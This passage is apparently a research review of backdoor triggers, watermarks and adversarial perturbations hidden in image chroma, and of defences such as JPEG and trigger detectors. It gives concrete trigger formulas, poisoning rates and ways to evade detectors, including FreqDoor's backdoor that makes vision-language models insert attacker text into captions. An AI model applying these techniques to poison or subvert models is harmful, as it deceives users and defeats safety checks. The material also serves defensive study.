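Wang and colleagues tested smoothing filters but not JPEG or any other compression. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both clean and poisoned images before training, as a developer might when storing or downloading a large dataset. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan's success rate fell to 12.4% with JPEG 2000, 13.1% with BPG and 12.5% with a neural-network codec. Random guessing among the ten categories would pick the target label 10% of the time. WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, still succeeded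 75% to 78% of the time with the same three codecs. The experiment does not separate the effect of losing colour detail from the effect of losing fine detail in general.

Li and colleagues restored FTrojan by making the neural-network codec give more data to areas of the picture with fine detail, which raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 94.9%. But the uneven compression also became part of the trigger. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 83.8% of the time with both the uneven compression and the colour pattern, and 42.1% of the time with the uneven compression alone.

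Resaving the restored traffic-sign images as JPEGs defeated the triggers again, with attack success rates of 25.6% at quality 90, 17.9% at quality 75 and 10.8% at quality 50. The team's own attack, which uses uneven compression as its trigger instead of an added pattern, still succeeded up to 95.7% of the time at quality 75. For this attack, the attacker must control the encoder.

A coarser colour pattern would survive better, as the 16-pixel wave described earlier did, but Wang and colleagues found that coarse patterns were harder for a model to learn. A trigger at (4, 4), which repeats every 16 pixels in each direction, succeeded only 44.7% of the time on GTSRB and 70.9% on CIFAR-10, while one at (28, 28) succeeded 98.7% and 99.9%. A likely reason is that ordinary pictures contain plenty of coarse colour variation, which makes a coarse trigger less distinctive.

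### Flickering blue in a video

In a video, an attacker can also change the colour of whole frames over time. Guo and colleagues used this against software that checks whether a camera is filming a live face or a recording of one. Their trigger makes the software accept a recording as live.

In frame j, the attacker multiplies every blue value by

(1 − Δ) + Δ cos(2π(j − 1)/T)

where Δ is the strength and T is the number of frames in a cycle. For training, the team used Δ = 0.07 and T = 2, so the multiplier alternates between 1 and 0.86. A blue value of 128 stays at 128 in one frame and falls to 110 in the next. The team chose blue because the eye is less sensitive to blue light, and judged a faster flicker less visible than a slower one.

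This trigger changes luma as well as chroma, although the paper calls it a chrominance trigger. Lowering blue from 128 to 110 lowers Cb by 9 levels and luma by about 2. To keep luma constant, the attacker would have to raise green by about 3.5 levels in the same frame. The faint flicker in brightness could help a viewer notice the trigger and help the network learn it.

The team poisoned only videos of live faces and kept their labels correct. With 30% of those videos poisoned, which is about 8% of the whole training set, the results depended heavily on which videos they chose:

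| Strength at test time | Random videos | Hardest videos | Hardest videos, with adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2.2% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 64.5% | 80.4% |
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 78.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 79.2% | 99.4% |

*Attack success on the main model, from Guo and colleagues.*

Finding the hardest videos requires access to all or most of the training data, which many attackers would not have. A second network was easier to poison. With 30% of the live videos chosen at random, the attack succeeded 79% of the time at a strength of 0.2.

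The highest success rates come from a trigger that people could probably see. At a strength of 0.3, blue falls by 60% in every other frame. Guo and colleagues call the trigger hardly noticeable only at strengths below 0.1. This may not matter to an attacker if the camera is unattended, because only the weaker signal in the training data must escape human inspection. The backdoor lowered the main model's accuracy on normal videos from about 99% to 97% or 98% when the team used the hardest videos.

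The trigger changes a whole frame uniformly, so chroma subsampling and resizing would leave it almost intact. Video compression might still weaken it by smoothing differences between frames, but the paper does not test this.

### Other triggers that use YUV or a single colour

Yue and colleagues convert images to YUV and apply a DCT, then alter luma as well as both chroma channels. They set a few coefficients to fixed values instead of adding a fixed amount, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. With correct labels, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images.

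The attack uses fairly coarse patterns so that they survive filtering, but these distort the image more than fine ones. A version with very fine stripes had a PSNR of 31.2 decibels and succeeded 97.2% of the time, but only 4.3% after a Gaussian filter. The coarse version had a PSNR of 24.1 decibels and still succeeded 86.1% of the time after filtering. In the chroma channels, 4:2:0 subsampling would preserve about 88% of the coarse patterns' amplitude, compared with 5% to 20% for the fine stripes, and would leave the luma part at full resolution.

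In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that FTrojan's trigger is visible when an image's frequencies are displayed instead of its pixels. Their alternative blends fine detail from another picture into the image and then smooths its frequency spectrum, without separating luma from chroma.

A non-exhaustive search of recent preprints found no trigger from 2025 or 2026 confined to chroma. The closest was a blue-channel trigger in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The method rounds one colour channel to a few evenly spaced values and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With 2.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and all labels correct, the coarsest setting succeeded 68.6% of the time in blue, 72.2% in green and 84.1% in red. The team rated only the blue version as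 stealthy.

The luma weights explain much of the difference in visibility. Rounding at that setting changes a channel by up to 16 levels before the errors are scattered, which changes luma by at most 1.8 levels for blue, 4.8 for red and 9.4 for green. Blue was also the least effective channel at a slightly finer setting, so an attacker who uses it to make the trigger less visible gets a lower success rate. The choice of images mattered even more here than in the video attack. With 1% of images poisoned, the blue trigger succeeded 1.4% of the time when the team chose images at random and up to 82.5% when it chose hard-to-learn ones.

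*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes a trigger that is almost the reverse of a chroma trigger. The attacker puts the signal in a faint fixed texture and brings the trigger's colour closer to the average colour of the area it covers, so that the colour does not reveal the trigger.

### A spread-out trigger for vision-language models

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, show that triggers spread over a whole picture also work on models that describe images in words. A Fourier transform splits a picture into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). FreqDoor keeps the phases of the original picture, which preserve most of its layout, and mixes some of its amplitudes with those of another picture:

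new amplitude = (1 − α) × original amplitude + α × other picture's amplitude

The standard setting is α = 0.15. When the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal caption or answer.

The attack succeeded on 99.6% of BLIP-2's captions for the Flickr8k photographs, 99.8% of InstructBLIP's and 98.4% of LLaVA's. On the more varied COCO photographs, the rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%. The attacker needs far more control than with FTrojan. Prodhan and colleagues trained the part of each model that connects its image encoder to its language model, and they poisoned 40% of the training pairs.

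FreqDoor does not specifically target chroma, so its success is evidence that spreading out a trigger works, but not that hiding it in colour does. The trigger is also not especially faint. At the standard setting, the PSNR is about 27.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 10 levels per RGB value, compared with 2 to 3 for FTrojan. Reducing α to 0.05 raised the PSNR to about 33 decibels but cut the success rate to 20–32%. Prodhan and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but did not test whether viewers could see it.

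Unlike FTrojan, FreqDoor relies mainly on coarse patterns. Its trigger succeeded 50% to 56% of the time when limited to low frequencies at test time, and at most 4% of the time when limited to middle or high frequencies. The coarse patterns help the trigger survive compression. After JPEG compression, its success rate on the Flickr8k photographs was 64.0% for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and 53.2% for LLaVA. A chroma trigger that was equally coarse would also survive subsampling well, but its patterns would be at the scales where people see colour best.

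## Watermarks and recovery data stored in chroma

A watermark is useful only if a program can still read it after people have saved, shrunk and shared the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this property robustness and lists compression, cropping, resizing and added noise among the changes a mark should survive. Owners use watermarks to prove that a picture is theirs, and AI companies use them to identify pictures their models generated. According to the survey, China requires marks on AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act provides for them.

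Chroma hides a fine pattern better than luma does, but JPEG preserves less of it there. Designers disagree about which of these matters more.

### Writing a bit into chroma and reading it back

*Robustness and Imperceptibility Enhancement in Watermarked Images by Color Transformation* (2019) describes a typical scheme without machine learning. The scheme converts the image to YUV and applies a wavelet transform, which splits each channel into a half-size coarse version and three sets of finer detail. It then applies a DCT to blocks of the coarse versions of U and V and stores each watermark bit by adjusting two coefficients in mirrored positions, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1).

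With the simplest wavelet, the coarse version is the average of each 2 by 2 square of pixels, apart from a constant factor. Suppose an 8 by 8 block of these averages in Cb has coefficients of 4 at (1, 2) and 7 at (2, 1). The block stores a 1 if the first coefficient is larger and a 0 if the second is larger. To write a 1 with a margin of 8, the program raises the first to 9.5 and lowers the second to 1.5. The reader repeats the transforms and compares the two coefficients, so it doesn't need the original picture.

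Chroma subsampling does not damage the mark, because an encoder that averages 2 by 2 squares stores the same numbers that carry it. Quantisation can damage it by rounding both coefficients to multiples of 13 at quality 75 and of 26 at quality 50. A wider margin protects the bit but changes the colour more.

| | Margin of 8 | Margin of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients written | 9.5 and 1.5 | 15.5 and −4.5 |
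| Change in Cb, typical and largest | 1.0 and 2.5 levels | 2.0 and 5.2 levels |
| After JPEG at quality 75 | 13 and 0, reads 1 | 13 and 0, reads 1 |
| After JPEG at quality 50 | 0 and 0, bit lost | 26 and 0, reads 1 |
| After JPEG at quality 25 | 0 and 0, bit lost | 0 and 0, bit lost |

*A worked example that uses JPEG's example chroma table and assumes that the blocks line up.*

Cropping and resizing move the block boundaries. If someone trims five columns from the left edge, the watermark reader divides the picture into the wrong blocks and compares coefficients that the embedder never adjusted. It has to find the original position and size before it can read the hidden data.

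The 2019 scheme also writes the message into luma, but in the finer detail, because coarse changes to luma would be too visible. The decoder then takes a majority vote among the channels for each bit. If each of the three copies had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because JPEG tends to damage U and V together.

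### The watermark in early Stable Diffusion

According to *The Stable Signature* (2023), the open AI image generator Stable Diffusion marked its pictures using an open-source library called invisible-watermark. The software-testing company Qodo reproduces a test script from Stability AI, Stable Diffusion's developer. The script looks for a 136-bit message, enough for 17 characters, using the library's default method, dwtDct. This method combines a wavelet transform and a DCT, much as the 2019 scheme does.

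The tests described on the *invisible-watermark* library's PyPI page "only take U frame to keep image quality". The mark therefore goes into a single chroma channel, and the stated reason is appearance rather than durability.

In each block, dwtDct writes one bit into the largest coefficient other than the block's average. A common way to store a bit in a single coefficient is to adjust its remainder. With the documented scale of 36, for example, the encoder could make the remainder after division by 36 equal to 9 for a 0 and 27 for a 1, and the decoder would check whether it is below or above 18. The bit can still be read correctly after any change smaller than 9, which is about 4.5 in the units of the worked example. In those units, JPEG can move a coefficient by 6.5 at quality 75 and by 13 at quality 50.

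The documentation nevertheless reports that the mark passed tests of JPEG compression, noise and brightness changes. It failed when the picture was reduced to half its original size, cropped or rotated. These tests used one large picture, and the page doesn't give the JPEG quality.

Later tests of DwtDct, probably with the same library, found it much weaker. *ONRW* (2026) hid 48 random bits in 256×256-pixel images and measured the share of bits that the decoder recovered correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

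| Treatment | DwtDct, COCO | DwtDct, ImageNet | DwtDctSvd, COCO | DwtDctSvd, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 44% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 42% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Resized to 0.7 | 72% | 73% | 99% | 99% |
| Resized to 0.3 | 48% | 57% | 99% | 98% |

*Bits read correctly, from ONRW. DwtDctSvd is a slower method that stores bits in a matrix decomposition of each block.*

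*WaterFlow* (2025) likewise detected the DwtDct watermark in none of 300 pictures after JPEG compression at quality 50. A measure that does not depend on the detection threshold was also close to chance, which suggests that the threshold was not simply too strict to detect what remained of the mark.

The library's own test may have gone better because its picture was larger. At 1,920 by 1,080, it had about 24 times as many pixels per message bit as the pictures in ONRW, which leaves more room to repeat each bit and average out errors. The test's JPEG quality is unknown, and a high setting could also have helped.

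Resizing to 0.7 leaves the DwtDct message garbled but perhaps still detectable. On average, about 35 of the 48 bits were correct in that test, and random guessing would do at least that well only about once in 1,000 tries. A program given the expected message could therefore often recognise the mark without recovering the full message.

WaterFlow still detected the DwtDctSvd mark in 75% to 88% of pictures after JPEG at quality 50, although ONRW found it no better than chance. If DwtDctSvd also writes to U, as the settings in the documentation suggest, a mark's survival probably depends on how the scheme stores its bits as well as on the channel it uses.

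### Why other designers choose luma

*OF-SemWat* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2025) puts its watermark in luma. The watermark stores a text description of the picture, so anyone who recovers the text can compare it with what the picture now shows. A 200-character description takes 1,000 bits, far more than most watermarks hold.

The program applies a Fourier transform to the luma channel, Y, and changes the strength of medium-fine waves. The team chose these because changes to coarse waves are too visible and ordinary processing often damages fine ones. To make the changes harder to see, the program weights each wave by the eye's sensitivity to it and weakens the mark in smooth areas.

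The paper doesn't explain why it uses luma instead of chroma, but capacity is a likely reason. The scheme spreads each bit over 128 waves, so 1,000 bits need 128,000 waves. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture has about 524,000 independent wave strengths in luma. After 4:2:0 subsampling, a chroma channel has only about 131,000, so the mark would use almost all of them, including the coarse waves that people see and the fine ones that JPEG removes.

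On AI-generated pictures of that size, the reader made no errors after JPEG at quality 70 or after shrinking to 0.7 scale, and got 0.2% of bits wrong at quality 30. At quality 5 it got half the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing. These results are much better than DwtDct's, but the mark is also stronger. Its PSNR of 34.3 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 5 levels per RGB value, compared with roughly 3 for DwtDct in WaterFlow's tests. The pictures were also larger, and Tondi and colleagues didn't test their method in chroma, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from using luma.

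### Watermarks in video

The usual argument for watermarking a video's chroma is again that viewers notice changes there less. Md Asikuzzaman and colleagues made this argument in 2014 for a family of wavelet-based schemes. As with photographs, though, subsampling can weaken the mark.

A non-exhaustive search found no video scheme from 2025 or 2026 that stores its watermark only in chroma. Recent schemes tend to use a neural network to decide where the mark goes. *DINVMark* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains its network on full RGB frames and passes the marked video through a second network that imitates HEVC, a common compression format. The first network can then learn to avoid changes that compression removes, which may include fine colour patterns. With 96 bits in a short clip, the system recovered more than 99.9% of bits correctly after light compression and 90.4% after heavier compression.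 Making the mark more visible, which lowered PSNR from 38.9 to 36.2 decibels, raised accuracy under the heavier setting from 81.8% to 94.2%.

### How learned watermarks treat colour

Most learned systems train two networks together. An embedder adds the message to a picture, and an extractor tries to read it after simulated cropping, compression and other edits. Training reduces a score, called the loss, that rises with both misread bits and changes to the picture.

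The penalty for changing the picture determines how the system treats colour. StegaStamp, which Matthew Tancik, Ben Mildenhall and Ren Ng introduced in 2020 to hide links in printed photographs, has training code that can weight the channels separately:

picture loss = w(Y) × MSE(Y) + w(U) × MSE(U) + w(V) × MSE(V)

Equal weights penalise a one-level error in luma as much as one in chroma. Raising the weight on Y pushes the mark into chroma, and raising the weights on U and V does the reverse. The noise thresholds from Watson and colleagues would justify a much higher weight on luma than on either chroma channel.

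However, that holds only for fairly fine patterns, and this loss, like PSNR, does not depend on how fine the pattern is. It penalises a smooth tint no more than an equally strong checkerboard. The tint is also more likely to survive the simulated edits, so training will probably favour it.

This may explain the colour shifts that some learned marks leave. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (Liang, Li and Sun, 2025) compares several marks on one photograph. The researchers saw colour changes across the whole picture with StegaStamp and in local areas with SSL, but found the marks from DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and TrustMark almost invisible. StegaStamp mostly altered coarse and medium patterns, which fits the explanation. However, these are the researchers' own judgments of a single example, not the results of a viewer test.

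Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, drop pixel-by-pixel penalties altogether. Their system, from Meta, relies on a discriminator, a network that learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while the embedder learns to fool it. The discriminator judges each picture without seeing its original, so it might accept a faint tint that looks natural. The team limits such changes by scaling the whole mark down and multiplying it by a visibility map:

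marked picture = original + α × (mark × map)

The map has high values at edges and in texture, where people are less likely to notice a change, and low values in flat areas such as sky. It has one value per pixel, so it scales changes to red, green and blue equally and can't allow a larger change in chroma than in luma.

Removing the map raised the system's visibility score from 0.44 to 1.34, and removing the discriminator raised it to 0.96. Meta trained this measure on an internal viewer study, and a score of 1 means 75% of people would notice the difference. An older Meta system, Video Seal 0.0, had the highest PSNR of nine watermarks, at 53.7 decibels, but its visibility score was 1.07 because it left small, conspicuous blobs.

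Pixel Seal scored 0.34 on the same set of AI-generated pictures, worse than TrustMark-P at 0.19 and InvisMark at 0.26. ColorVideoVDP ranked the three in the same order. After cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change were applied together, Pixel Seal's decoder recovered 91% of bits correctly, compared with 94% for InvisMark and 52% for TrustMark-P. But Pixel Seal hides 256 bits, while InvisMark hides 94 and TrustMark-P hides 100.

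### Adversarial pictures that authorised users can restore

Chroma can also store the data needed to undo a perturbation. *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (2018) proposed the reversible adversarial example, a picture that misleads other people's models but that authorised users can restore exactly. The owner adds a perturbation to the picture and then hides a record of the perturbation in the result. An authorised program extracts the record, removes the changes made to hide it and subtracts the perturbation.

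Storing the recovery data in the same channel as the perturbation can overwrite part of the perturbation and weaken the attack. *Reversible attack based on adversarial perturbation and reversible data hiding* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by perturbing luma and storing the recovery data in chroma. *Efficient and transferable reversible adversarial attacks utilizing YUV color space* (Fan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division and computes the perturbation against several models at once so that it works on more unknown models.

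The hiding method must itself be reversible. *Reversible Attack based on Local Visual Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) uses prediction-error expansion, which guesses each value from its neighbours, doubles the error in the guess and adds the bit to be hidden:

new error = 2 × old error + bit

Suppose a chroma value is 103 and its neighbours predict 101, so the error is 2. To hide a 1, the encoder doubles the error and adds 1, which makes the error 5 and the value 106. The decoder makes the same prediction, finds an error of 5 and reads the bit as 1 because 5 is odd. Halving 5 and rounding down gives the old error of 2, which restores the value to 103. Chroma suits this method because it varies smoothly in most photographs, so the predictions are usually close and doubling the errors changes little.

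The chroma channels can hold only a limited amount of data, though. The 2021 paper gives the method's maximum as one bit per pixel in each channel, or two across both chroma channels. An FGSM perturbation of luma needs one bit per pixel to record whether each value rose or fell, while a perturbation of red, green and blue would need three. An attack that can change luma by any whole number of levels from −8 to 8 could need about four bits per pixel before compression. Yin and colleagues reduce the amount of recovery data by perturbing only the regions that most influence the model's answer.

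Recompressing the file breaks the recovery. If JPEG changes the stored value of 106 to 105, the reader finds an error of 4 and extracts a 0 instead of a 1. If JPEG changes it to 104, the reader extracts the right bit but wrongly restores the value to 102. Such a mistake can spoil the predictions for neighbouring values, and a single wrong bit can make compressed recovery data unreadable. Chroma subsampling does even more damage, and rounding during colour conversion can also cause errors.

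Stronger error correction, of the kind that watermarks use, could preserve the record, but the restored image would only approximate the original, because JPEG also changes the luma values from which the program must subtract the perturbation. The perturbation may survive, because JPEG preserves luma better than chroma. An authorised user who receives a recompressed copy could therefore have a picture that still misleads models and no way to restore it. The process is reversible only if everyone who handles the file leaves its pixels unchanged and saves it in a lossless format such as PNG, which rules out most social networks.

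## Finding and removing changes hidden in chroma

A defender can remove fine colour patterns with little computation by blurring chroma or resaving the picture as a JPEG. Coarse patterns are harder to remove because doing so also removes colour that the model may need. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on perturbations that also change brightness.

### Looking at chroma on its own

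An image editor can display Cb or Cr as a grey picture. This turns differences in colour into differences in brightness, which people see in much finer detail.

Suppose someone adds a Cb ripple 3 levels high to a photograph of a grey wall, and the ripple appears at 8 cycles per degree on a reviewer's monitor. At that fineness, the viewers tested by Watson and colleagues needed about 12.5 levels to detect noise in Cb but only 3 in luma. The ripple is therefore well hidden in the full picture and only just visible when Cb appears as brightness. Raising the contrast eightfold makes it obvious:

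displayed value = 128 + 8 × (Cb − 128)

The ripple is now 24 levels high, about eight times the threshold.

The same formula turns a whole brick wall black, because the brick pixel used earlier has a Cb of 103, which gives −72. Subtracting the average Cb of the surrounding area instead of 128 fixes this but also hides any broad tint. A reviewer should therefore look at both versions.

Natural colour noise can defeat the method. If a photograph taken in dim light has random Cb variations of about 5 levels, raising the contrast amplifies them along with the ripple. Averaging can still recover a repeating pattern. The backdoor trigger FTrojan puts the same pattern in each of the 49 blocks of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, and averaging the blocks would cut the noise from 5 levels to about 0.7. An adversarial perturbation made for a single picture usually doesn't repeat and may look like noise.

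JPEG compression also causes false alarms, because an ordinary 4:2:0 file often shows 16-pixel squares in its chroma. Its blurred colour edges can hide a colour shift of less than a pixel. The arithmetic supports inspecting chroma this way, but there seems to be no published test of how well reviewers do it.

### Removing all the colour

Converting a picture to greyscale removes almost all of a perturbation that leaves luma fixed, if the program uses the same luma weights as the attacker. A program that averages red, green and blue instead turns a ten-level rise in Cb into a brightness change of 4.8 levels. One that uses the BT.709 weights leaves a change of 1.2 levels.

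In tests by Aydin and colleagues, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on the NIPS 2017 images. Training the classifier on greyscale pictures would probably recover some of the loss. The team suggests that an attacker could weaken the defence by changing luma slightly.

The loss can be much greater when a task depends on colour. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, a robot model with ordinary training completed 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of tasks in three simulated test suites, but only 0%, 10.0% and 0% when the images were greyscale. A version trained on images with randomly altered colours and lighting kept almost all of its performance in greyscale, completing 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8% of tasks.

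A hidden chroma change would probably have little effect on a robot trained with random colours, but that robot also can't reliably choose objects by colour. In 80 real trials, the researchers told the robot to pick up either a red or a blue ball. The version trained with random colours succeeded 39 times and picked up the wrong ball 37 times, little better than tossing a coin. The ordinary version succeeded 63 times and picked up the wrong ball only twice.

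### Removing only the fine colour

Blurring Cb and Cr while leaving luma sharp preserves the broad colours that a robot or a flower classifier needs. A 4-by-4-pixel moving average reduces stripes that repeat every 4.3 pixels, the spacing of FTrojan's coarser pattern, to 7% of their original amplitude, but it leaves 91% of the amplitude of a wave that repeats every 16 pixels. A 16-by-16 average removes that wave completely, but it leaves 90% of one that repeats every 64 pixels and makes the colours of small objects bleed into their surroundings.

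Blurring only chroma may be a better defence against FTrojan than blurring the whole picture. Wang and colleagues filtered all the colour channels, and even their mildest Gaussian blur lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.4 percentage points. A Wiener filter, which adjusts its smoothing to the local detail, cut attack success on traffic signs to 3.5% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 16.9 points. Removing all colour from CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy of the classifier in the chroma-shift study by only 7.4 points. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the damage from blurring comes from losing luma detail, which a chroma-only blur would preserve.

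Chroma subsampling acts like a mild blur, with the survival factors given earlier. JPEG then quantises what is left, which removes more of the fine chroma and some fine luma.

### Early tests of JPEG as a defence

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that most training photographs are JPEGs, so recompressing an altered picture might bring it closer to what the classifier learned from. They attacked the OverFeat classifier with FGSM, then saved the altered pictures as JPEGs at quality 75.

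| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% |

*Accuracy on ImageNet, from Dziugaite and colleagues. Without an attack or recompression, it was 58%.*

The researchers also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped. They shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the altered pictures. With a budget of one level, accuracy fell to 7%, whereas JPEG itself had raised it to 48%, so the benefit came from the particular changes that JPEG makes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that the benefit comes mainly from the loss of fine detail.

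Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, retrained a classifier separately on JPEGs at each of nine quality settings. Each of the nine models then classified the picture at all nine settings, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 29.0% to 79.6%. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 82.7%, almost the same as without an attack. Both attacks targeted the original model and made no allowance for the defence.

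Chroma subsampling may explain one result from Das and colleagues. DeepFool's success rate fell most steeply when they first saved the pictures as JPEGs at quality 100, which barely changes luma. They suggest that DeepFool may put most of its perturbation in chroma, where subsampling removes it, but they did not measure this or repeat the test with 4:4:4. They also mention a simpler explanation, that DeepFool's changes are only just large enough to work, so almost any disturbance can undo them. Measurements by Pestana and colleagues count against the chroma explanation, since a similar attack, DDN, changed luma about 1.5 times as much as Cb.

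### Attacks that allow for compression

An attacker who expects JPEG can include it in the search for a perturbation. But JPEG rounds its coefficients, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the result and doesn't show the attacker how to improve the perturbation. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation and searched for perturbations that worked at several compression levels. Against a model defended by JPEG, this attack succeeded up to 691 times as often as the baseline attack, which is possible only if the baseline succeeded less than 0.15% of the time.

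*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers who ignored a compression defence with those who adapted to it. It tested JPEG and several neural-network codecs, some of which aim for realism by filling in plausible detail where compression has removed the original.

| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores defence | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
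| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

*Accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, from Räber and colleagues. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural-network codecs.*

JPEG therefore protects well against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but hardly at all against one who does. Relying on a direct attack to test a defence is a common mistake, as the results for the Hyperprior codec show. A direct attack left accuracy at 78.8%, which made the defence look perfect, but only because the codec gave the attacker useless gradients. Accuracy fell to 1.0% when the attack instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the codec.

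The realistic codec was more robust, but its 34.5% accuracy was measured against an attack of only ten steps. In a separate run on 5,000 pictures, 400 steps lowered accuracy to 19.2%, and at a budget of 16/255 it fell to 1.3%. Adding the codec to 11 classifiers that already resisted attacks lowered the accuracy of all of them. An earlier paper from the same group, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), also proposed compression as a defence. Räber and colleagues later found that the apparent benefit of compressing a picture several times came largely from gradients that gave the attacker little help, as with Hyperprior.

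Adapting an attack to JPEG doesn't always fully restore its success rate. *DRIFT* (2026) places an adversarial patch in a robot's view. Saving the camera images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and adapting the attack to JPEG raised it to only 28.7%. At quality 75 and above, the original patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time in two of the four test suites.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces each picture to a few colour levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and then blurs the result. With two levels and no blur, accuracy without an attack was only 27.5%. With blurring, it was 89.3% without an attack and 80.2% under the strongest attack tested. When the attacker allowed for the defence, scores for outlining objects fell by at most another 1.4 points. These results are more encouraging than those for JPEG, but a different kind of attack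 might do better, as one did against Hyperprior.

Compression can also happen too early to help, for example if a service compresses a picture when it arrives and then lets someone alter it before the model processes it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies perturbations added after compression and argues that compression makes them more effective. The paper describes the perturbation budgets as identical, but its default settings give attacks on compressed pictures at least twice the budget of attacks on ordinary ones, which may explain some of the effect.

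None of these experiments confined the attack to chroma. JPEG should restrict a chroma attacker more than a luma attacker, because it stores colour more coarsely. An informed attacker could still use a smooth colour wave that repeats every 16 pixels. On a flat background, this wave survives JPEG compression at quality 75 with a height of only 1.1 levels, but people can see it more easily than a finer wave of the same strength.

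### Why cleaning luma leaves a chroma perturbation intact

Pestana and colleagues designed a defence called ResUpNet after finding that ordinary attacks change luma more than chroma. It converts a picture to YCbCr, adds random noise to Y and passes the noisy Y through a neural network that reconstructs a clean version. A second network, already trained to recognise objects, supplies information about shapes and textures. ResUpNet then combines the new Y with the original Cb and Cr and converts the result to RGB.

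ResUpNet does not change a perturbation confined to chroma, though noise or smoothing in luma might disrupt an attack that barely works.

ResUpNet did well against the attacks it was built for, which changed all three channels. Without it, PGD reduced the accuracy of three classifiers to below 1%, from original values between 71.8% and 75.9%. The team compared ResUpNet with Pixel Deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours, and BaRT, which applies several random transformations. ResUpNet gave the highest accuracy under FGSM and PGD at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, and under DDN at every setting. At a budget of 0.04, the results were mixed. The paper shows the recovered accuracies only in charts, and it describes no attack designed to defeat ResUpNet.

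These results fit the earlier finding that FGSM usually fails once its luma part is removed. They show that luma is important to ordinary attacks, but not that the chroma in an untrusted picture is safe to leave uncleaned. A version that cleaned all three channels would also deal with changes hidden in chroma, though it might lose some colour accuracy.

### Searching training data for triggers

Fine patterns that are hard to see in a picture can stand out in its DCT, because ordinary photographs contain little fine detail. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) used this difference to detect backdoor triggers by training a network to tell the DCTs of altered and unaltered pictures apart. They made the altered pictures by adding random blocks, noise, shadows and faint copies of other pictures to clean ones, without using any real triggers.

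The detector caught an average of 98.5% of pictures with triggers, across three datasets and eight kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, a version that used pixels instead of the DCT caught between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

False alarms are a larger problem than the average suggests. Half of each test set was clean, so the reported accuracy and detection rates imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. If an attacker poisoned 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, which was enough for FTrojan, the detector would also flag more than 1,100 clean ones. A developer with plenty of data could discard every flagged picture, but checking each one by eye would take much longer.

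The detector also needs training pictures similar to those it will check. The version trained on CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered versions lowered this to about 17%, but detection of one trigger, a faint blend with another picture, fell from 96% to 46%.

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to evade their own detector. They repeatedly calculated which pixel changes would push a classifier towards the chosen label, and filtered out the fine detail each time. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with an average of 75.5% for blurred random patterns and photographs. After further training on the smooth trigger, the detector was 82.5% accurate on it and caught 89.4% of smooth triggers it hadn't been trained on. Filtering the classifier's training data with the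 detector cut the smooth trigger's success rate to 18.0%.

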